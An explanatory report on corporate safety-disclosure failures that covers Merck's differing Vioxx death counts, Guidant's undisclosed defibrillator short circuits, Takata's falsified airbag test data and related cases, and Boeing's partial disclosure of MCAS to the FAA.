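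The dispute is about how to count deaths. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every death in the group to which the patient was first assigned, even if the patient had stopped taking the drug. An on-treatment analysis excludes deaths that occur more than a short time after the last dose. Psaty and Kronmal accepted that the on-treatment method can be better at detecting a harm that occurs only while people take a drug. But it misses the deaths of patients who feel ill, stop their pills and die a month later. Merck's plan for the safety data in these trials specified an intention-to-treat analysis.

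One of Merck's statisticians carried out that analysis in April 2001. Three months later, the company sent FDA a safety report with different numbers.

| Deaths, rofecoxib against placebo | Patients with Alzheimer's disease | Patients with mild cognitive impairment | Both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 against 3 | 21 against 9 | 34 against 12 |
| Report to FDA, July 2001 | 14 against 8 | 15 against 9 | 29 against 17 |

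Each group had slightly more than 1,000 patients across the two trials. In the internal analysis, which adjusted for age and sex, the risk of death on rofecoxib was 2.99 times the risk on placebo, with a confidence interval of 1.55 to 5.77. Merck told FDA that its review of the deaths did not identify a specific increased risk.

The report to FDA counted deaths differently for each trial, and both methods made rofecoxib look safer than the internal analysis did. For the patients with Alzheimer's disease, the report extended the count to three months after the trial ended, which added five deaths on placebo and one on rofecoxib. For those with mild impairment, it left out deaths more than 14 days after treatment stopped, and the rofecoxib total was six lower than in the internal analysis while the placebo total was the same.

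Both versions happen to total 46 deaths, which makes it easy to see how much the choice mattered. If the drug had no effect and the groups were the same size, each death would be equally likely to occur in either group. A split at least as uneven as 29 to 17 would then occur about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as 34 to 12 about one time in 600.

FDA noticed the excess of deaths even in the weaker numbers. In December 2001 it wrote to Merck to ask whether the safety board and ethics committees overseeing the mild-impairment trial knew about it. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial had no safety board, and Merck had not told the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue. Merck added that the trial was still blind, meaning the staff running and monitoring it did not know who was taking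 the drug.

The reply is hard to reconcile with Merck's own slides for a meeting that November. The slides combined the two trials with a third, which Merck had stopped early, and showed 2.56 times the risk of death on rofecoxib in the intention-to-treat analysis. Even the on-treatment analysis showed 2.43 times the risk, and neither result seemed likely to be due to chance. Blinding is a reasonable ground for keeping results from the doctors treating the patients, but trials usually have an independent safety board so that someone outside the company can see the results without unblinding those doctors, and this trial had no such board.

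Merck gave FDA part of its evidence on deaths in 2001 but did not provide the intention-to-treat data until 2003, and then without detailed analysis or comment. FDA knew enough to be worried but did not know that Merck's own statistician had found a threefold risk.

The trial in people with mild impairment continued for about two more years after the internal analysis, and in 2002 Merck asked participants to renew their consent. During those two years, another 20 people died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. Kronmal's analysis of the complete data from both trials found 57 deaths on rofecoxib, 21 of them from heart disease, and 29 on placebo, 6 of them from heart disease. The journal articles on the trials, published in 2004 and 2005, reported some of the deaths without any statistical test and described rofecoxib as well tolerated. The 2004 article called all 11 of the deaths it reported "non-drug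 related". Firms make the same kind of judgement when deciding whether a death in a post-approval study requires a 15-day report to FDA.

### The withdrawal and the lawsuits

Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, after the safety board of the APPROVe trial recommended stopping it. By then, a study of Kaiser Permanente patient records had also linked the drug to heart attacks, although FDA did not yet have Sentinel, its system for searching such records. The published report on APPROVe stated that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of use, which would have meant that most people who took Vioxx for a short time were not at extra risk. The *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the report in 2006. NEJM Clinician (2006) quoted the journal's statistical consultant as saying that "one could not conclude from the data" that shorter courses were safe.

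About 9,200 lawsuits were pending in the United States by early 2006, according to CMAJ. Merck contested them one at a time, and its lawyer wrote in February 2007 that the company had won more than two-thirds of the cases juries had decided. He offered this as evidence that the critics had told only part of the story. These verdicts are weak evidence about disclosure, because a jury could believe that Merck had hidden a risk and still doubt that Vioxx had caused a particular person's heart attack.

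In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims, without admitting fault. Four years later it agreed to pay $950 million to resolve federal criminal and civil cases, and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before FDA had approved that use. The civil settlement also covered allegations, which Merck did not admit, that it had made misleading statements about the drug's safety for the heart.

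## Correcting a defect without telling its users: Guidant defibrillators

Guidant, an American maker of heart devices, found a fault in one of its defibrillators in 2002. It corrected the fault in new units but did not tell doctors for three years. The evidence of the fault came from devices that had failed inside patients. The FDA received part of this evidence during those three years and did not publish it. Guidant later pleaded guilty to withholding other information from the agency.

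### How the defibrillator failed

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, with wires running to the heart. If the heartbeat becomes dangerously chaotic, the device charges and delivers a high-voltage shock to restore the rhythm. Without that shock, the patient can die within minutes.

In some units of Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR, the insulation deteriorated on a wire in the connector block, where the heart wires join the device. When the device fired, the current could jump back into the device's circuitry instead of travelling to the heart. FDA (2005) warned doctors that this could damage the circuit and leave the device unable to deliver a shock. One theory is that Guidant put critical parts too close together when it made the device smaller.

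The fault gave no warning, and FDA knew of no test that could predict whether or when a particular unit would fail. The agency also found too little evidence to recommend checking units with a trial shock. A doctor could therefore learn of the danger only by hearing that other units of the same model had failed.

### From the first failures to the recall

Much of what is public about Guidant's internal decisions comes from the *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006). Guidant commissioned the panel, but the panel's chairman, a Miami cardiologist, chose the other members. The panel interviewed staff and read internal documents but did not check whether the company had given it everything relevant.

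In April 2002, Guidant changed how it made the Prizm 2 to prevent the short circuits. In May, after two failures, it opened a "trend", its term for a formal investigation of similar faults. It made a second manufacturing change in November, but it did not retrieve the older units, and surgeons implanted about 4,000 more of them over roughly a year. Guidant shipped some 1,300 of these from its own stock after the correction, and the rest were already with its sales staff or in hospitals.

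Guidant closed the trend in April 2003 and reopened it in November 2004, by which time it knew of 21 failures. In between, an engineer monitored the problem and chose not to reopen the trend because new units no longer had the fault. As Myerburg and colleagues pointed out, this overlooked the patients who still had older units. Guidant's rules normally required it to open a trend after four similar failures in 12 months, and ten units short-circuited in the year to May 2004.

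Senior managers did not review that decision. The chief medical officer of Guidant's heart-rhythm division learned of the failures in March 2004 while chatting with a sales representative at a conference. The division contacted doctors only if a device performed worse than expected or if the division had advice that would improve patients' outcomes. The Prizm 2's overall reliability exceeded Guidant's target, so a rare but potentially fatal fault did not meet the first condition.

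On 14 March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a genetic heart disease, died while mountain-biking after his Prizm 2 defibrillator short-circuited. Ten days earlier, Guidant had learned of another patient who survived a cardiac arrest after the same failure, according to the New York Times article *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (Meier, 2005). FDA received reports of both cases on 10 May, 67 days after Guidant learned of the survivor's case. The reporting limit was 30 days, though it is unclear when the company established that the device had short-circuited.

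In mid-May two of Oukrop's doctors, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, met Guidant officials, who told them the company had fixed the problem in 2002. The doctors said they urged Guidant to warn others and that it refused. Neither doctor believed the officials had mentioned the patient who nearly died.

Guidant finally wrote to doctors on about 23 May (25 May according to Myerburg and colleagues), as the New York Times was preparing to publish the story. In the letter, it disclosed about 25 other failures and advised against routine replacement. On 17 June, at FDA's urging, Guidant announced a recall of about 29,000 devices, including two other models that had short-circuited, the Contak Renewal and Renewal 2. The recall left patients and their doctors to decide whether to replace a device. In *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005), an FDA official said that Guidant should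 have treated the matter as a recall in May. Myerburg and colleagues concluded that, under its own criteria, Guidant would have neither sent a letter nor issued a recall without the newspaper article.

### Why 28 failures was a minimum

By the time of the recall, Guidant knew of 28 failures among about 26,000 Prizm 2 units made before the April 2002 correction, or about one in 930. The true number was probably higher, because damage could go unnoticed until the device tried to deliver a shock. If the patient then died, the death could be mistaken for one caused by heart disease. Doctors often learned of a death only after the burial, when the device was hard to recover for testing.

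The failure rate was also likely to rise as the insulation aged. The table gives Guidant's figures from December 2005, as Myerburg and colleagues reported them. All the units were made before the relevant correction.

| | Prizm 2 DR | Renewal and Renewal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units distributed | About 26,000 | About 16,000 |
| Failures reported in patients | 32 (0.12%) | 35 (0.22%) |
| Deaths associated with those failures | 2 | 5 |
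| Projected failure rate for units still implanted | 0.10% to 0.24% | 0.72% to 1.83% |
| Returned units that failed in laboratory tests | 19 of 3,279 (0.58%) | 25 of 2,063 (1.21%) |

The laboratory rate for the Prizm 2 is nearly five times the reported rate. It is not a reliable estimate for all units, because the returned ones were not a random sample and the tests were designed to provoke failures, but it shows that some devices had an unreported fault. Guidant's projections were uncertain too. In June it expected 0.20 to 0.59 per cent of the Renewal devices to fail over their lifetime, and by September it had raised the range to 0.72 to 1.83 per cent for those still implanted.

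Doctors could not have worked out the risk from Guidant's published performance reports. In the 2004 edition, Guidant estimated that 98.14 per cent of Prizm 2 units would still be in service after three and a half years, but it did not separate short circuits from other faults or from batteries running down. A failure rate of about one in a thousand would not have been noticeable within the remaining 1.86 per cent.

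### Was replacement more dangerous than the defect?

Guidant said it had kept quiet to protect patients, because telling them about a rare fault would lead some to have the device replaced, and the surgery could harm more people than the fault. Shareholders alleged in lawsuits that executives were instead protecting a pending $25.4 billion takeover by Johnson & Johnson. Guidant denied that money had influenced the decision.

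The medical argument is strong. Burkhardt and Wilkoff (2005), in *Malfunctions in implantable cardiac devices*, put the risk of replacement surgery, including infection and complications of sedation, at 1 per cent or more, about nine times the rate of known Prizm 2 failures. Both heart specialists had consulted for Guidant and its two main rivals, but a later Canadian study by Gould and colleagues (2006) found an even higher risk. Of 533 patients whose defibrillators had been replaced after safety warnings, 31 needed another operation because of complications and two died.

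These rates measure different harms. Most complications of surgery are treatable, but a patient whose defibrillator fails when it is needed will often die. Some doctors therefore argued that every such failure should count as a death, even if paramedics saved the patient. On that basis, the highest projected death rate for the Prizm 2 was 0.24 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent among the Canadian patients. The Canadian rate is imprecise because it is based on only two deaths, but the comparison suggests that routine replacement would not have helped the average Prizm 2 patient. FDA likewise told patients that replacement might be riskier than keeping the device.

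Guidant also had reason to expect unnecessary operations. In one survey, up to 30 per cent of the heart-rhythm specialists who responded recommended replacement even when only one device in 10,000 malfunctioned. After Medtronic, a rival, warned in February 2005 that batteries could drain too quickly, about 13,000 of 87,000 patients had their devices replaced. Burkhardt and Wilkoff thought these operations had almost certainly caused more complications than the battery fault would have.

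However, the best choice for the average patient may not be the best for a particular patient. Someone who has already needed a shock is more likely to need another, and a young patient may depend on the device for longer. Oukrop's doctors said they would have replaced his device quickly if they had known of the fault. They might have misjudged the risks, but they could not weigh them because Guidant had not told them about the fault.

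The defence also fails for the 4,000 old units that surgeons implanted after the first correction. Those patients were having an operation anyway and could have received a corrected device at no extra surgical risk. At the failure rates reported or projected for old units, between 0.10 and 0.24 per cent, the expected number of failures among them is about four to ten. Guidant could have prevented most of these by taking back the old stock, even if it had told existing patients nothing.

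Guidant made a similar choice with the Renewal, whose risk of failure was much closer to the estimated risk of surgery. It stopped shipping old Renewal units from the factory in August 2004, but an internal committee recommended that hospitals keep implanting those already supplied. There were then 283 in the field and 85 on consignment. The committee also proposed that sales staff blame delivery delays on a manufacturing issue. In January 2005 it considered letting the remaining units be used up, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot".

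Myerburg and colleagues did not dispute that replacing a defibrillator could be dangerous, and they described Guidant's products as extremely reliable. But they judged the company's silence inconsistent with informed consent, which requires telling patients about new risks even after treatment. They thought Guidant had no right to make clinical decisions for doctors or to withhold the information doctors needed to make them. They recommended that Guidant consider halting shipments and retrieving unused stock whenever it corrected a life-threatening defect, and that it tell hospitals, doctors and patients about any uncorrected devices already implanted.

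### What FDA knew but did not publish

Guidant had given FDA some information about the short circuits. It had reported individual failures to the agency's public database and mentioned the manufacturing change in its 2003 annual report. In February 2005, about a month before Oukrop died, it sent FDA another annual report showing that ten Prizm 2 units had short-circuited in a year. Meier (2005), in *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices*, found the figure in a table on page 60 of a 96-page section on defibrillators.

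This may have been FDA's first clear indication of how often the fault occurred. Earlier annual reports had used the term "electrical overstress" instead of "electrical short", although the new report listed the two as separate categories. Guidant had filed the new report eight months after the period it covered ended, compared with three months in each of the previous three years. The company insisted that it had made all required disclosures.

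FDA treated these annual reports as confidential. When the New York Times requested several years of them under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency refused, arguing that they contained trade secrets. It reversed itself on appeal without giving a specific reason and released much of the data. Daniel Schultz, who ran FDA's device centre, told Meier that separating publishable from confidential material in hundreds of filings would take too many resources. He was not familiar with the February report and could not say what proportion of such reports his staff reviewed within the 90 days FDA policy required.

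Hauser said that disclosure in February might have saved Oukrop's life. That seems possible but unlikely, because FDA would have had to read the report, recognise the danger and warn doctors within a few weeks, and Oukrop would then have needed an operation. Routinely publishing failure counts could have helped other patients, though, since doctors would not have had to wait for an official to notice the pattern.

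FDA kept a much larger body of device reports out of its public database until 2019. Its alternative summary reporting programme let manufacturers, with permission, send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of a separate public report on each event. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that firms had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. In 2016, fewer than 100 surgical stapler malfunctions appeared in the public database, while nearly 10,000 went into the hidden one.

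FDA had defended the programme as an efficient way to review well-understood events. That is a reasonable argument for summaries, but not for keeping them from doctors. FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released its records of about 5.7 million incidents. Manufacturers had given FDA this information, but FDA had left it out of the database that doctors and researchers used.

### The criminal case

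Boston Scientific bought Guidant in 2006. Federal prosecutors charged Guidant in February 2010, and in April it pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours. According to the Justice Department, Guidant admitted making a materially false statement about the Prizm 2 in a submission to FDA and failing to notify the agency that it had corrected the Renewal devices to reduce a risk to health.

These admissions weaken Guidant's claim that it made every required disclosure. They also conflict with the 2006 report by Myerburg and colleagues, who accepted that Guidant had reported the defects to FDA as the regulations required.

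The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* describes what prosecutors believed lay behind the Renewal offence. They said Guidant had advised its sales representatives to tell doctors that "nothing was broken" and had falsely assured FDA that its changes were meant to improve the manufacturing process and did not correct a flaw that threatened patients.

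Judge Donovan Frank rejected the first plea agreement on 27 April 2010, partly because it did not put Guidant on probation. In January 2011 he accepted the same financial penalty of about $296 million and added three years' probation, as MPR News' *Judge adds probation to $296M fine in Guidant device plea deal* (2011) reported. The penalty was a fine of about $254 million and a forfeiture of about $42 million. Guidant also had to report to the probation office every quarter and submit to unannounced inspections of its records.

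In a later civil case over the old stock, the government alleged that Guidant had knowingly sold defective devices that hospitals then implanted in patients covered by Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Boston Scientific and its subsidiaries agreed in 2013 to pay $30 million to settle. The Justice Department's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million* states that these claims remained allegations, apart from the conduct admitted in the criminal case. James Allen, who had received one of the defective devices and brought the original lawsuit, was awarded $2.25 million of the settlement.

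### Philips and the breathing machines

A similar dispute arose in June 2021, 16 years after the Guidant recall, when the Dutch manufacturer Philips recalled millions of breathing machines. Most were used to treat sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The foam that muffled the machines' noise could break down, and patients might inhale particles or chemicals from it. FDA inspectors later found that Philips had corresponded with a supplier in 2015 about the foam's deterioration.

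Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent FDA 30 reports that it had linked to the foam. Over the next two and a half years, the agency received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 that mentioned a death. Most of this increase came after the recall, when patients knew what to look for, and the reports do not establish that the foam caused the deaths. But in 2023 ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that Philips had received more than 3,700 complaints about the problem in the 11 years before the recall and had not passed most of them to FDA when it received them.

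Philips replied that it had assessed complaints case by case and acted once it understood how significant the problem was in early 2021. It also said that later tests had found the foam unlikely to cause appreciable harm, but FDA did not consider those tests sufficient. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle American injury claims, without admitting fault.

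## Falsified test data: Takata airbags and other cases

Takata altered its test results, whereas Guidant did not disclose failures it had recorded and critics accused Merck of choosing which deaths to count. Takata, a Japanese company that made more than a fifth of the airbag systems sold worldwide in 2015, admitted that it had altered results for about 15 years. By September 2024, NHTSA had confirmed 28 American deaths from exploding Takata inflators (Claims Journal, 2024). The count had not changed by July 2026, and NHTSA's figure for alleged injuries was at least 400 (BTW Media, 2026). The recall, the largest in American history, covers about 67 million airbags in the United States.

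### Why the inflators burst

An airbag inflator is a steel housing that contains pressed wafers or tablets of solid propellant. In a crash, the propellant ignites and produces gas, which escapes through vents and fills the bag within a fraction of a second. The propellant is meant to burn in layers from the outside in. If too much burns at once, pressure rises faster than the gas can escape, because the vents do not widen.

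Takata's main propellant contained ammonium nitrate. In a report that NHTSA ordered, TK Holdings (2016), Takata's American subsidiary, explained that this propellant was less toxic than the alternatives and produced gas more efficiently, so inflators could be smaller and lighter. But ammonium nitrate absorbs water, and its crystals change structure as the temperature varies. Takata used an additive to stabilise the crystals, but many of its inflators had no drying agent.

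NHTSA hired a propellant chemist, Harold Blomquist, to review the investigations by Takata, the carmakers and several laboratories. *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D* describes how moist air slowly passes the inflator's seals. For the first few years, a smaller charge that lights the main propellant absorbs most of the water. Once that charge is about 2 per cent water by weight, the main propellant takes up moisture faster. Daily heating and cooling then makes small ammonium nitrate particles in the damp propellant merge into larger ones, leaving pores. This requires only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent water by weight. In a crash, the porous propellant burns all at once instead of layer by layer, and the housing bursts and throws steel fragments into the car.

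Blomquist estimated that an inflator becomes dangerous 6 to 25 years after manufacture, depending on the climate and the car. Some early inflators failed instead because Takata had made their propellant badly and it was not dense enough. The others appear to have been made as intended. They had passed Takata's batch tests and met the carmakers' specifications.

### What Takata altered

Takata's American subsidiary tested each new inflator twice for the carmaker that had ordered it, first as a prototype and then as it came off the production line. Takata generally needed a passing report from the second round before it could sell the inflator. It then tested samples from each batch.

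In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, Takata admitted that it had fabricated, removed or altered results from all of these stages between about 2000 and 2015. Most of the false data concerned the force and speed of inflation or the toxicity of the gas. Takata also admitted withholding results that showed inflators rupturing. Three executives called removing or altering bad results "XX-ing" the data. In February 2005 one of them wrote to the others that they had "no choice" but to give a carmaker manipulated figures.

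The earliest example concerns Takata's first ammonium nitrate inflator for driver airbags. According to TK Holdings, a carmaker told Takata in February 2000 to change the shape of the propellant wafers, although Takata's engineers feared that the new shape would vary in density. Production was due to start in June, and the two rounds of testing usually took more than three months. In late May, three inflators ruptured during tests. The final report to the carmaker, dated 23 June, omitted the ruptures and contained other figures that did not match the test data. Production began that month.

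Two Takata engineers documented the discrepancies that autumn. TK Holdings told NHTSA that nobody seemed to have acted on their reports, and that it did not know how widely one of them had circulated. A grand jury gave a fuller account in December 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) alleges that an executive, Shinichi Tanaka, told a junior engineer to remove ruptures from a report, and that another executive, Hideo Nakajima, signed an internal comparison of the real and reported results months later. The quoted passage is almost identical to TK Holdings' description of one engineer's report, so the comparison and the report are probably the same document. If so, and if the allegation is true, an executive had known about the false report since 2000.

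Takata set up a compliance committee and a whistleblower hotline around 2006, but neither uncovered the fraud. The company admitted that employees had complained to senior managers in America about the integrity of its data, and that senior executives knew of some falsified tests by 2009. It disciplined nobody until 2015, and the people most involved kept their jobs or were promoted. After inflators began rupturing on the road, executives continued to withhold the true test results from carmakers.

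These admissions are strong evidence of what the company did, but they do not prove that any individual was guilty. The agreement barred Takata from publicly contradicting them, so its later silence is not further evidence that they are true.

### Did the false reports hide the fatal defect?

Takata has a partial defence. TK Holdings attributed the 2000 test ruptures to the grinding of one propellant ingredient, a step Takata stopped that October. New tests, finished in March 2001, produced no ruptures. The company said later expert analysis found that the grinding had not caused the ruptures on the road. It also argued that the tests carmakers specified could not have predicted damage from years of heat and humidity.

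Blomquist broadly supports the argument about the tests. He found that the standard environmental tests tended to dry out the propellant, although moisture was the danger. Even honest reports of these tests might therefore not have revealed the defect behind many of the later ruptures.

The defence is weaker for the early inflators. The change of wafer shape left Takata short of presses, so it sent the factory a research press that could not monitor the force it applied. This risked the low density that engineers had feared, and recalls in 2009 and 2010 covered propellant made on that press. A carmaker that knew three inflators had just burst might well have delayed production, giving Takata time to find a better press. Takata also put inflators containing the ground ingredient into cars between June and October 2000, and did not tell the carmaker about the new round of tests.

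Takata accepted in its plea that the carmakers would have demanded a solution or refused the inflators if they had known the true results. Safety Research & Strategies (2017), an American vehicle-safety consultancy, dismissed this as "Nonsense!" and rejected the idea that carmakers knew nothing of Takata's quality problems. TK Holdings' report provides some support for the consultancy's view. An inflator ruptured at a carmaker's own facility in October 1999, and it and Takata discussed the cause, which Takata believed was bad welding. Takata had an interest in sharing the blame, but the carmaker could have contradicted this account if it was false. Even so, knowing about one rupture in an early test is different from knowing about three in the final round.

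### How NHTSA came to depend on Takata

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. It relies on carmakers to certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the carmakers relied on Takata's tests of its inflators. Carmakers also crash-tested new cars fitted with Takata airbags, but those tests could not show how the propellant would behave after ten summers in Florida.

NHTSA questioned Takata directly in late 2009, after inflators had begun to rupture on the road and the first two recalls had taken place. It closed its investigation in 2010. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, alleged in *CAS Statement on Takata Consent Decree and Fine* (2015) that Honda and Takata had misled the agency and diverted attention from the propellant. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA later found that Takata had given it selective, incomplete or inaccurate data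 from at least 2009.

Takata did not admit that finding. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015) on its settlement with the company, known as a consent order, lists two narrower admissions: Takata had failed to report a defect within five days in connection with six recalls, and it had handed over documents under two of NHTSA's investigative orders without the required explanations. The missing explanations mattered because NHTSA had few engineers to work out what a mass of test records meant.

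Even if it had cooperated fully, Takata might have struggled to identify the dangerous inflators. Claims Journal's *U.S. Lawmakers Allege Takata Manipulated Data to Hide Airbag Issues* (2016) reported that former managers had described "chronic" quality failures at Takata's North American plants, which made it hard to find the faulty units among tens of millions. In December 2014 several carmakers formed a group, which eventually had ten members, to investigate independently of Takata. They had the money and the cars to investigate, but they formed the group more than six years after the first recall.

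### The penalties

Takata pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in February 2017. Its finance chief, Yoichiro Nomura, entered the plea and called certain employees' actions "deeply inappropriate" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017). The table combines the criminal sentence with the civil penalty that NHTSA had imposed in November 2015.

| Payment | Amount | When due |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25 million | Within 30 days of the plea |
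| Compensation for injured people | $125 million | Within 30 days of the plea |
| Compensation for carmakers | $850 million | After the sale of Takata |
| Civil penalty, cash | $70 million | Under the 2015 consent order |
| Civil penalty, conditional | Up to $130 million | If Takata broke the order's terms or NHTSA found more violations |

The criminal fine was about 3 per cent of the $771 million minimum under the federal sentencing guidelines. Prosecutors accepted the lower figure because Takata could not afford both a guideline fine and compensation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*, they gave it no further leniency because of the length of the fraud, the involvement of executives and the danger to drivers. Most of the $1 billion went to carmakers, who were legally the victims of the fraud because they had bought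 inflators relying on false reports. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017 and sold most of its business to a competitor the next year.

The court also imposed three years' probation and an outside monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. Takata had already agreed under the 2015 order to accept a separate monitor for five years, appoint a chief safety officer and stop supplying ammonium nitrate inflators of the affected type by the end of 2018. NHTSA could order further recalls if Takata failed to prove the remaining inflators safe.

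Prosecutors charged Tanaka, Nakajima and a third executive, Tsuneo Chikaraishi, with conspiracy and wire fraud. All three were in Japan when Takata pleaded guilty, and Michigan Public's *Takata pleads guilty to knowingly selling faulty airbags* reported that extradition would require negotiation. In September 2023, the department's page for *United States v. Tanaka et al. (Takata Corporation)* still listed the case as pending, and none of the three had been convicted.

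### When the false data went to an authority

Takata sent its false reports to its customers, whereas in three other cases the falsified data went to an authority deciding whether to allow a product.

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for manufacturers, who submitted its reports to FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording the change, and reported examinations that nobody had performed. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, grew suspicious of a rat study of the painkiller naproxen. Inspectors then visited the laboratory and compared its reports with its records. In 1983 a jury convicted three former employees in a case about studies from the 1970s. EPA reviewed the laboratory's pesticide studies and found most of those it examined invalid, so manufacturers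 had to repeat many of them for products already in use.

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, falsified evidence about how long its medicines lasted. Makers establish a shelf life by storing a drug under fixed conditions and testing it at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months later than it told FDA, and ran others on the same day or within days of each other when they should have been months apart. It admitted making false statements in annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007, but Dinesh Thakur, a former executive, said he had found fabricated data in an internal review in 2004. He took his evidence to FDA in 2005, after leaving the company. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

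Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, cheated on tests required for government certification. In April 2023, after an insider reported the cheating, it disclosed that it had altered door linings for side-impact tests of models totalling about 88,000 cars. An outside committee reported 174 more irregularities that December. In some crash tests Daihatsu had set off the airbags with a timer, although the cars it sold used sensors. The oldest case dated from 1989, and cases became more common after 2014. The committee blamed very tight development schedules, much as Takata's plea cited "immovable production deadlines". Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and the transport ministry revoked the certification of three. Most of the others passed when rechecked, so the false results had not always concealed an unsafe car, but neither the ministry nor drivers could tell which cars were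 safe until someone repeated the tests.

### What checks on the data would have caught

The Industrial Bio-Test scandal helped produce the good laboratory practice rules, which FDA issued in 1978 and EPA in 1983. Laboratories must write a plan before each safety study, record measurements as they make them, and keep the original entry legible when they correct it. A quality-assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, checks the report against the raw data. The laboratory must also keep the data and preserved specimens and let government inspectors see them.

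These rules would have made it much harder to replace dead rats, because the number, identity and weight of the animals would have had to agree across several sets of records. They would not necessarily stop a technician from inventing a plausible measurement at the bench. They also cover only certain laboratory safety studies, so they would not have applied to Takata's inflators, Daihatsu's crash tests or Ranbaxy's shelf-life tests.

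Inspectors can look for falsified data by comparing a firm's reports with its instrument records. At Ranbaxy, the dates recorded by laboratory equipment could have shown that staff had run the three-month and six-month tests together. At Takata, an engineer found the false figures within months by comparing the June 2000 report with the test data. NHTSA or a carmaker could have done the same if it had asked for the original data and Takata had kept them intact. Inspections work less well when a firm has time to prepare, and FDA has usually announced its visits to foreign drug factories in advance.

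Takata's plea agreement required the company to periodically audit what it told customers against the original test results. Takata also had to keep its test data for at least five years in a form that nobody could alter, and to test inflators typical of its mass production so that it could not submit specially made ones. These terms are sensible, but Takata agreed to them only after millions of its inflators were under recall.

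Retained samples let someone else repeat a test. FDA began requiring laboratories to keep samples from studies comparing generic drugs with the original brand after some American firms secretly submitted the brand-name product as their own in the 1980s. A retained sample can expose a substituted or substandard drug, but it cannot show that Ranbaxy tested a drug on the wrong date. A stored inflator would not have revealed Takata's slow defect either, because it would not have spent years in a hot, humid car. Inflators that had been used in cars were more useful. Takata and other investigators fired more than 220,000 inflators, many from old cars, and Blomquist reported that dangerous pressures became more common with age and in certain regions.

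An official who watches a test can confirm that it took place and record the result before the firm edits it. A witness would have seen Takata's three ruptures in May 2000. Daihatsu's altered door linings and airbag timers would have been harder to spot unless the witness had first chosen a car from the production line and examined it. Volkswagen's cars could have passed with any witness present, because their software recognised the emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Officials also cannot observe every animal throughout a two-year rat study.

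These checks establish whether a firm carried out the required tests honestly, but not whether those were the right tests. None of the carmakers' specifications reproduced the combination of moisture and temperature that damaged Takata's propellant. According to TK Holdings, the company did not begin developing a specification that did so until late 2015 or early 2016, about 15 years after the first of these inflators went on sale.

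## Telling one part of a regulator and not another: Boeing and MCAS

Boeing first described its MCAS software to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in 2015, and that description appears to have been true at the time. Boeing then extended what the software could do and told only some of the FAA's staff. The officials who decided how much training pilots needed kept relying on the old description, and airlines flew the Boeing 737 MAX with manuals that did not mention MCAS. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

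### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, and as a result its nose tended to rise in a sharp, corkscrew-like turn at high speed. Airline pilots would not normally fly such a turn, but the FAA could have refused to certify an aircraft that handled badly in one. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

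Test flights in 2016 revealed that the aircraft also had a handling problem at low speed, when it was close to stalling, and Boeing extended MCAS to deal with the problem.

| | Original design | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Speed range | Mach 0.6 to 0.8 | Mach 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Largest stabiliser movement in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What triggered it | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |

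Mach 0.2 is about 150 miles an hour near the ground, so MCAS could now operate just after take-off. Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser because it produces less force at low speed and has to move further for the same effect. The stabiliser's full nose-down travel was slightly under 5 degrees, so two activations could use up nearly all of it. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

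The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing, and a small vane near the nose measures it. The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one on any given flight. In the original design, MCAS also required the aircraft to be in a turn tight enough to press people into their seats. The redesign removed that condition, so a faulty sensor could set off MCAS by itself.

Boeing had built MCAS into an older trim system, whose computer read the sensor on its own side of the aircraft. The company's safety analysts accepted this because the rule against letting a single fault cause a failure applies only to "catastrophic" failures, and they had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight two grades lower, as "major". In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

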